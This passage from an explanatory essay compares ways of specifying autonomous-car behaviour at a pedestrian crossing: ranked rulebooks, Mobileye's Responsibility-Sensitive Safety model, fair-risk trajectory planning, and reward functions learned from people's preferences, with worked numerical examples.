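| Drive past the woman | 1 in 100,000 | 1 | 0 s |
| Stop for the woman | 0 | 0 | 54 s |
| Drive past the man | 1 in 100,000 | 0 | 0 s |
| Stop for the man | 0 | 0 | 54 s |

The car stops for both of them and never moves again. Setting off always carries some risk of a collision, perhaps 1 in a billion, while staying parked in a quiet spot carries less. Because collision risk ranks first, the lower rules on yielding and delay can't make up for that difference and never have any effect. The reward that penalized only collisions had the same result.

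The designer can get the car moving by making the top rule count only risk above a limit, such as 1 in 50,000. The risk to each person is then within the limit. The car stops for the woman because yielding ranks above delay, however many cars are waiting, and it drives past the man because only delay is left to consider. No single penalty for collisions could produce both of these desired results.

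The limit still allows some people to be hit. If cars drove past a million bystanders at a risk of 1 in 100,000 each, they would hit ten. A designer could lower the limit, or count the remaining risk again at the same rank as delay. Censi and colleagues allow rules of equal rank to be merged into a weighted sum, so risk could again be traded against delay, but only after the woman's right has been settled. At the official prices, the car would then stop for the man again, since $1.42 of risk outweighs 30 cents of delay.

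Strict ranking can also hold up traffic. If pedestrians arrive in a steady stream, the car waits for all of them, because no amount of delay outweighs a failure to yield. If yielding to pedestrians also ranks above making way for emergency vehicles, an ambulance has to wait behind the car. The designer can add rules for these cases, but the list soon gets long. Censi and colleagues used about 15 rules for driving in a limited area and estimated that it would take about 200, including "do not scare farm animals", to cover Massachusetts or Singapore completely.

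Ranking blame above harm can make a crash worse. In one of the team's planned scenarios, the car is travelling at 9.5 m/s when two vehicles appear about 12 metres ahead, one driving the wrong way in the car's lane. The car can brake at only 3.5 m/s², so it needs nearly 13 metres to stop. If all collisions count equally, it swerves and hits the vehicle in the opposite lane, because that gives it more distance to slow down. If collisions that are the car's fault count as worse, it stays in its lane and hits the wrong-way vehicle at a higher speed.

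Without a separate rule for injuries, a car with this ranking would hit a jaywalker rather than swerve into a parked van. The team's sample hierarchy for a taxi avoids this by putting human safety at the top, with comfort and progress at the bottom.

Censi and colleagues argue that national or global regulations, not engineers, should set the order of priorities for safety and liability after public debate. Manufacturers would rank the rest. This makes sense for matters such as comfort, but manufacturers would also decide any conflict that the regulations leave unranked, and regulators may be tempted to leave the most controversial ones open.

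Of these proposals, rulebooks have the best evidence of use on real cars. Censi and colleagues say that nuTonomy's production code used them, though they note that the paper may not represent the company's current or future products. Later research has continued to use priorities, including *Beyond Scalar Rewards* and the reward in which Abouelazm and colleagues ranked progress alongside risk.

### Assuming that other people behave reasonably

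Another way to keep a safety-first car moving is to limit which dangers it must guard against. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) took this approach at Mobileye, a driving-technology company, in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*. They point out that a car on a highway can't protect itself if all the vehicles around it steer into it, and that it could avoid every such situation only by staying in the parking lot.

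The *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (RSS) model requires a car never to cause a crash, provided that other people behave within reasonable limits. It expresses five common-sense rules mathematically: don't hit anyone from behind, don't cut in recklessly, don't insist on the right of way, take care where the view is limited, and avoid a crash if you can do so without causing another.

For a car following another in the same lane, the smallest safe gap is

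$$d_{\min}=\left[v_r\rho+\tfrac12 a_{\text{accel}}\rho^2+\frac{(v_r+\rho\,a_{\text{accel}})^2}{2a_{\text{min brake}}}-\frac{v_f^2}{2a_{\text{max brake}}}\right]_+$$

Here v_r is the speed of the rear car and v_f that of the front car. The front car brakes at up to a_max brake. The rear car takes ρ seconds to respond, during which it may accelerate at up to a_accel, and then brakes at a_min brake or harder. The first three terms give the distance the rear car needs to stop, and the last gives the distance the front car covers while stopping. The plus sign means that a negative result counts as zero.

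For an invented example, let both cars travel at 15 metres per second (34 mph), with a response time of half a second, acceleration of up to 2 m/s² and braking by the rear car of at least 4 m/s². If each car is 5 metres long, the assumption about the front car's brakes determines how much traffic one lane can carry:

| Hardest braking assumed for the car ahead | Smallest safe gap | Cars per lane per hour |
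|---|---:|---:|
| 6 m/s² | 21.0 m | 2,080 |
| 8 m/s² | 25.7 m | 1,760 |
| no limit | 39.8 m | 1,210 |

With no assumed limit on how hard the car ahead can brake, the rear car must allow for it stopping instantly, and the lane carries about 40% less traffic than with a limit of 6 m/s². But a limit that helps traffic may be too low. The Volvo in the Tempe crash could brake at about 9 m/s², so a car following it with a gap based on 8 m/s² might hit it if the Volvo made a full emergency stop.

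Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that no collisions occur if everyone stays within the assumed limits and responds as the model requires. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) used a theorem prover, a program that verifies each step of a proof, to check the part about cars travelling along a lane. Many crashes happen when someone breaks the assumptions, and neither proof covers those cases.

The model's rules for pedestrians depend on who has priority. Pedestrians have it on a typical residential street, and cars have it beside a sidewalk on a faster road, where a driver needn't expect someone to run out. At a crossing with signals, priority depends on the light, so a car with a green light can pass a pedestrian waiting at the kerb at normal speed. If she steps out while the car can still stop safely, it must stop, even though she is crossing on red. If she steps out too late for the car to stop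 safely and it hits her, the car isn't responsible under the model.

A car would have no reason to stop for a pedestrian at a crossing if its software assumed that the pedestrian would stay put. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues say that vehicles must yield to pedestrians who have priority, but their definition of danger concerns only collisions. One of their examples assumes that a standing pedestrian takes half a second to respond and can accelerate and brake at 2 m/s², and so can move only 50 centimetres before stopping. If the pedestrian waits a metre from the car's path, the car can apparently pass without creating what the model defines as a dangerous situation. Unless the designer adds a separate rule for yielding, a pedestrian who keeps well back could still have to wait.

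Designers also have to assume how fast a pedestrian hidden from the car might plausibly run. The speed they assume for a hidden child, for example, determines how fast the car may pass a school. A car that expected someone to run out from behind every parked vehicle at the worst possible speed would crawl along most streets.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set the limits, because setting them involves a tradeoff between safety and traffic flow. According to *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021), the line in RSS between assertive and aggressive driving depends on what a particular society accepts. Boston and Singapore might reasonably choose different gaps between cars. Mobileye's paper includes a design for a system that would follow RSS, but the design isn't evidence that any car on the road follows it.

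### Fair shares of risk

Money and ranked rules both require the designer to compare a pedestrian's safety with other people's interests. A third approach, supported by an expert group that advised the European Commission, starts with how much risk each person bears. *Ethics of Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Bonnefon, Černy and colleagues, 2020) sets out the group's 20 recommendations (ETSC, *Ethics of automated vehicles*, 2020). The group calls for pedestrians and cyclists to receive a level of protection similar to that of other road users. It treats dilemmas about whom to hit as an extreme case of managing everyday risk.

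Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022), in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, built a planner to put this into practice. It works in four steps:

1. The planner generates many possible paths and calculates each road user's risk on each path.
2. It sorts the paths by validity. A path that exceeds a *maximum acceptable risk* is allowed only if there is no better kind available.
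3. It calculates a cost for each path in the best available group.
4. It follows the cheapest path for one time step, then starts again.

Risk is the probability of a collision multiplied by the harm it would do:

$$R=p\times H$$

Harm runs from 0 to 1 and rises with the sudden change in speed that a person suffers. For road user A in a collision with B, that change is

$$\Delta v_A=u\times\frac{m_B}{m_A+m_B}$$

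where m is mass and u is the speed of one relative to the other, which depends on how fast each is moving and in what direction. If a 2,000 kg car hits a standing 70 kg pedestrian at 13 metres per second, her speed changes by about 12.6 metres per second and the car's by only 0.4. The team estimated how such changes relate to serious injury from US crash data, with separate formulas for people inside and outside vehicles. It left out age and sex.

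When valid paths exist, the cost of a path combines risk, comfort and the car's own progress. The risk part is a weighted sum of four principles:

- *Bayes* counts the average risk over all road users.
- *Equality* counts the average difference in risk between pairs of road users.
- *Maximin* counts the greatest harm that anyone could suffer, however unlikely it is.
- *Responsibility* reduces the weight given to the risk of people who helped cause it, for example by breaking a traffic rule.

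The last principle is meant to discourage people from running in front of cars they know will stop. But software can't easily tell why someone is breaking a rule. Geisslinger and colleagues mention the difference between a careless pedestrian and one running for her life. Motorized road users always carry some responsibility because their mass and speed create most of the danger.

### What the fairness terms do at the crossing

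Suppose a collision would do the woman harm of 0.3. Her risk if the car drives on is then 3 in a million, and the risk to everyone in a vehicle is close to zero. If the maximum acceptable risk is 2 in a million, the car must stop whenever stopping is a valid option, however long the queue is. If the maximum is 5 in a million, driving on is also valid, and the planner weighs her risk against ride comfort and the car's progress.

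The man gets the same treatment in either case because his risk is the same. The principles distribute the risk of injury fairly, but they don't account for the woman's claim to use the road to cross. The cost function also leaves out delay to the drivers behind.

Those drivers also lower two of the terms. When only the woman and the car are present, the average risk is 1.5 in a million and the equality term is 3 in a million. With eight more drivers waiting safely behind, these fall to 0.3 and 0.6 in a million. The woman is in as much danger as before, but these two terms give the planner less reason to protect her when more safe people are nearby.

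The equality term can even favour a plan that is worse for one person and better for nobody. Consider two plans for a car and a pedestrian, with risks in millionths:

| | Pedestrian's risk | Car's risk | Average | Difference | Sum |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Plan 1 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Plan 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 |

If the average and the difference have equal weight, the second plan scores better, even though its only effect is to put the passenger in more danger. Philosophers call this the levelling-down objection to equality. With two road users, giving the equality term less than half the weight of the average prevents this result. The other terms may also prevent it in practice, but Geisslinger and colleagues used equal weights in their tests.

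Equal weights don't give the principles equal influence either. Maximin ignores probability, so at the crossing it would contribute 0.3, about 100,000 times the woman's risk. The team therefore raises the harm to a power γ, which shrinks it, but γ would have to be between 10 and 11 to match her risk here. Most people asked to vote on the weights would not realize they also needed to vote on γ.

### The planner in simulation

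Geisslinger and colleagues ran their fair planner in 2,000 simulated scenarios, some recorded on real roads and some designed to be dangerous. They compared it with a selfish planner, which minimized only the car's own risk, and a standard planner, which did not account for risk, using the 100 highest risks for each group of road users. The car faced about the same risk with the fair planner as with the selfish one, while other road users faced much less. Risk fell most for pedestrians and cyclists, but they still faced the highest risk because a collision harms them more.

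This result suggests that a car could protect others with little added risk to its passengers, but the fair planner was scored on the same risk estimates it was designed to reduce. Harm in simulated accidents is a better measure, and the fair and selfish planners caused about the same amount of it to other road users. The team attributes this to errors in the risk model and the small number of accidents. Both explanations are plausible, so the simulations haven't yet shown that the fair planner would prevent injuries.

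The other road users in these scenarios followed fixed paths and didn't react to the car, so the team couldn't test the responsibility principle. The team also reported only risks and accidents, so the effect on traffic flow is unknown. Geisslinger and colleagues acknowledge that the planner needs to accept some risk to avoid freezing. If every path exceeds the maximum risk, the planner ignores progress until a valid path appears, so a limit set too low could leave the car standing in the road.

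Geisslinger and colleagues say that society should agree on the weights and the maximum risk, and they planned user studies to find out what people want. Their university in Munich said in February 2023 that the software had run only in simulation and that tests on a research vehicle called EDGAR would follow (TUM, 2023). Nothing suggests that a robotaxi company uses it.

*Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (2026) proposes a planner that can assess risk from the perspective of any road user. Planners that trade risk against progress usually consider possible harm to the automated car itself. At the crossing, assessing risk only from the car's perspective would miss nearly all the danger of driving on, because that danger is to the woman.

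### Weights learned from people's preferences

All of these proposals need numbers or rankings that somebody must supply. One way to get them is to show people pairs of drives, ask which is better, and train a reward function to agree with the answers. A common method assumes that people choose drive A over drive B with probability

$$P(A\text{ over }B)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(G(A)-G(B))}}$$

where G is the return. The more often people choose A, the higher its learned return.

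The answers depend on whom the developer asks. In an invented survey about the crossing, 80% of passengers prefer the drive in which the car goes first, and only 10% of pedestrians do:

| Passengers among those asked | Prefer driving on | Return of driving on minus return of yielding |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 75% | 62.5% | +0.51 |
| 50% | 45% | −0.20 |
| 25% | 27.5% | −0.97 |

Each person's survey answers stay the same, but the car drives on in the first case and yields in the others. A company can easily survey its passengers because they have its app and have just finished a ride. A person left at the kerb is harder to survey, because they aren't a customer and may not know which company's car went by. Knox and colleagues suggest judging passenger experience by whether people use the service again. This is probably more reliable than a survey, but it leaves out everyone who never booked a ride.

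Imitation learning has a similar bias. Recorded driving shows what people choose behind the wheel, and they might choose differently on foot. Waymo gets feedback from both riders and communities, but it hasn't published how much weight it gives each.

Experts are another possible source, as in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* and its follow-up on landing a simulated spacecraft. Experts can judge which landing is better because everyone agrees on what a landing is for, but an engineer's preference about how a car should behave at a crosswalk has no special authority over a wheelchair user's.

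Learning also leaves part of the design to the developer. Knox and colleagues note that these methods traditionally learn only the weights of factors that a designer has already chosen. If right of way isn't among those factors, the method can't learn to weigh it, however many answers it gets. A neural network can learn its own factors, but then there is no evident way to check the result without already knowing the right objective. Checks such as comparing a crash with a parked car would catch some errors. Knox and colleagues consider it unacceptable to trust a learned reward blindly in driving.

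A developer could at least recruit people who walk, cycle and use wheelchairs on the streets where its cars operate, and show them each encounter from the kerb as well as from the car. It could also publish each group's answers before combining them, so that cities could see whether the car's behaviour reflected broad agreement or only the preferences of the largest group.
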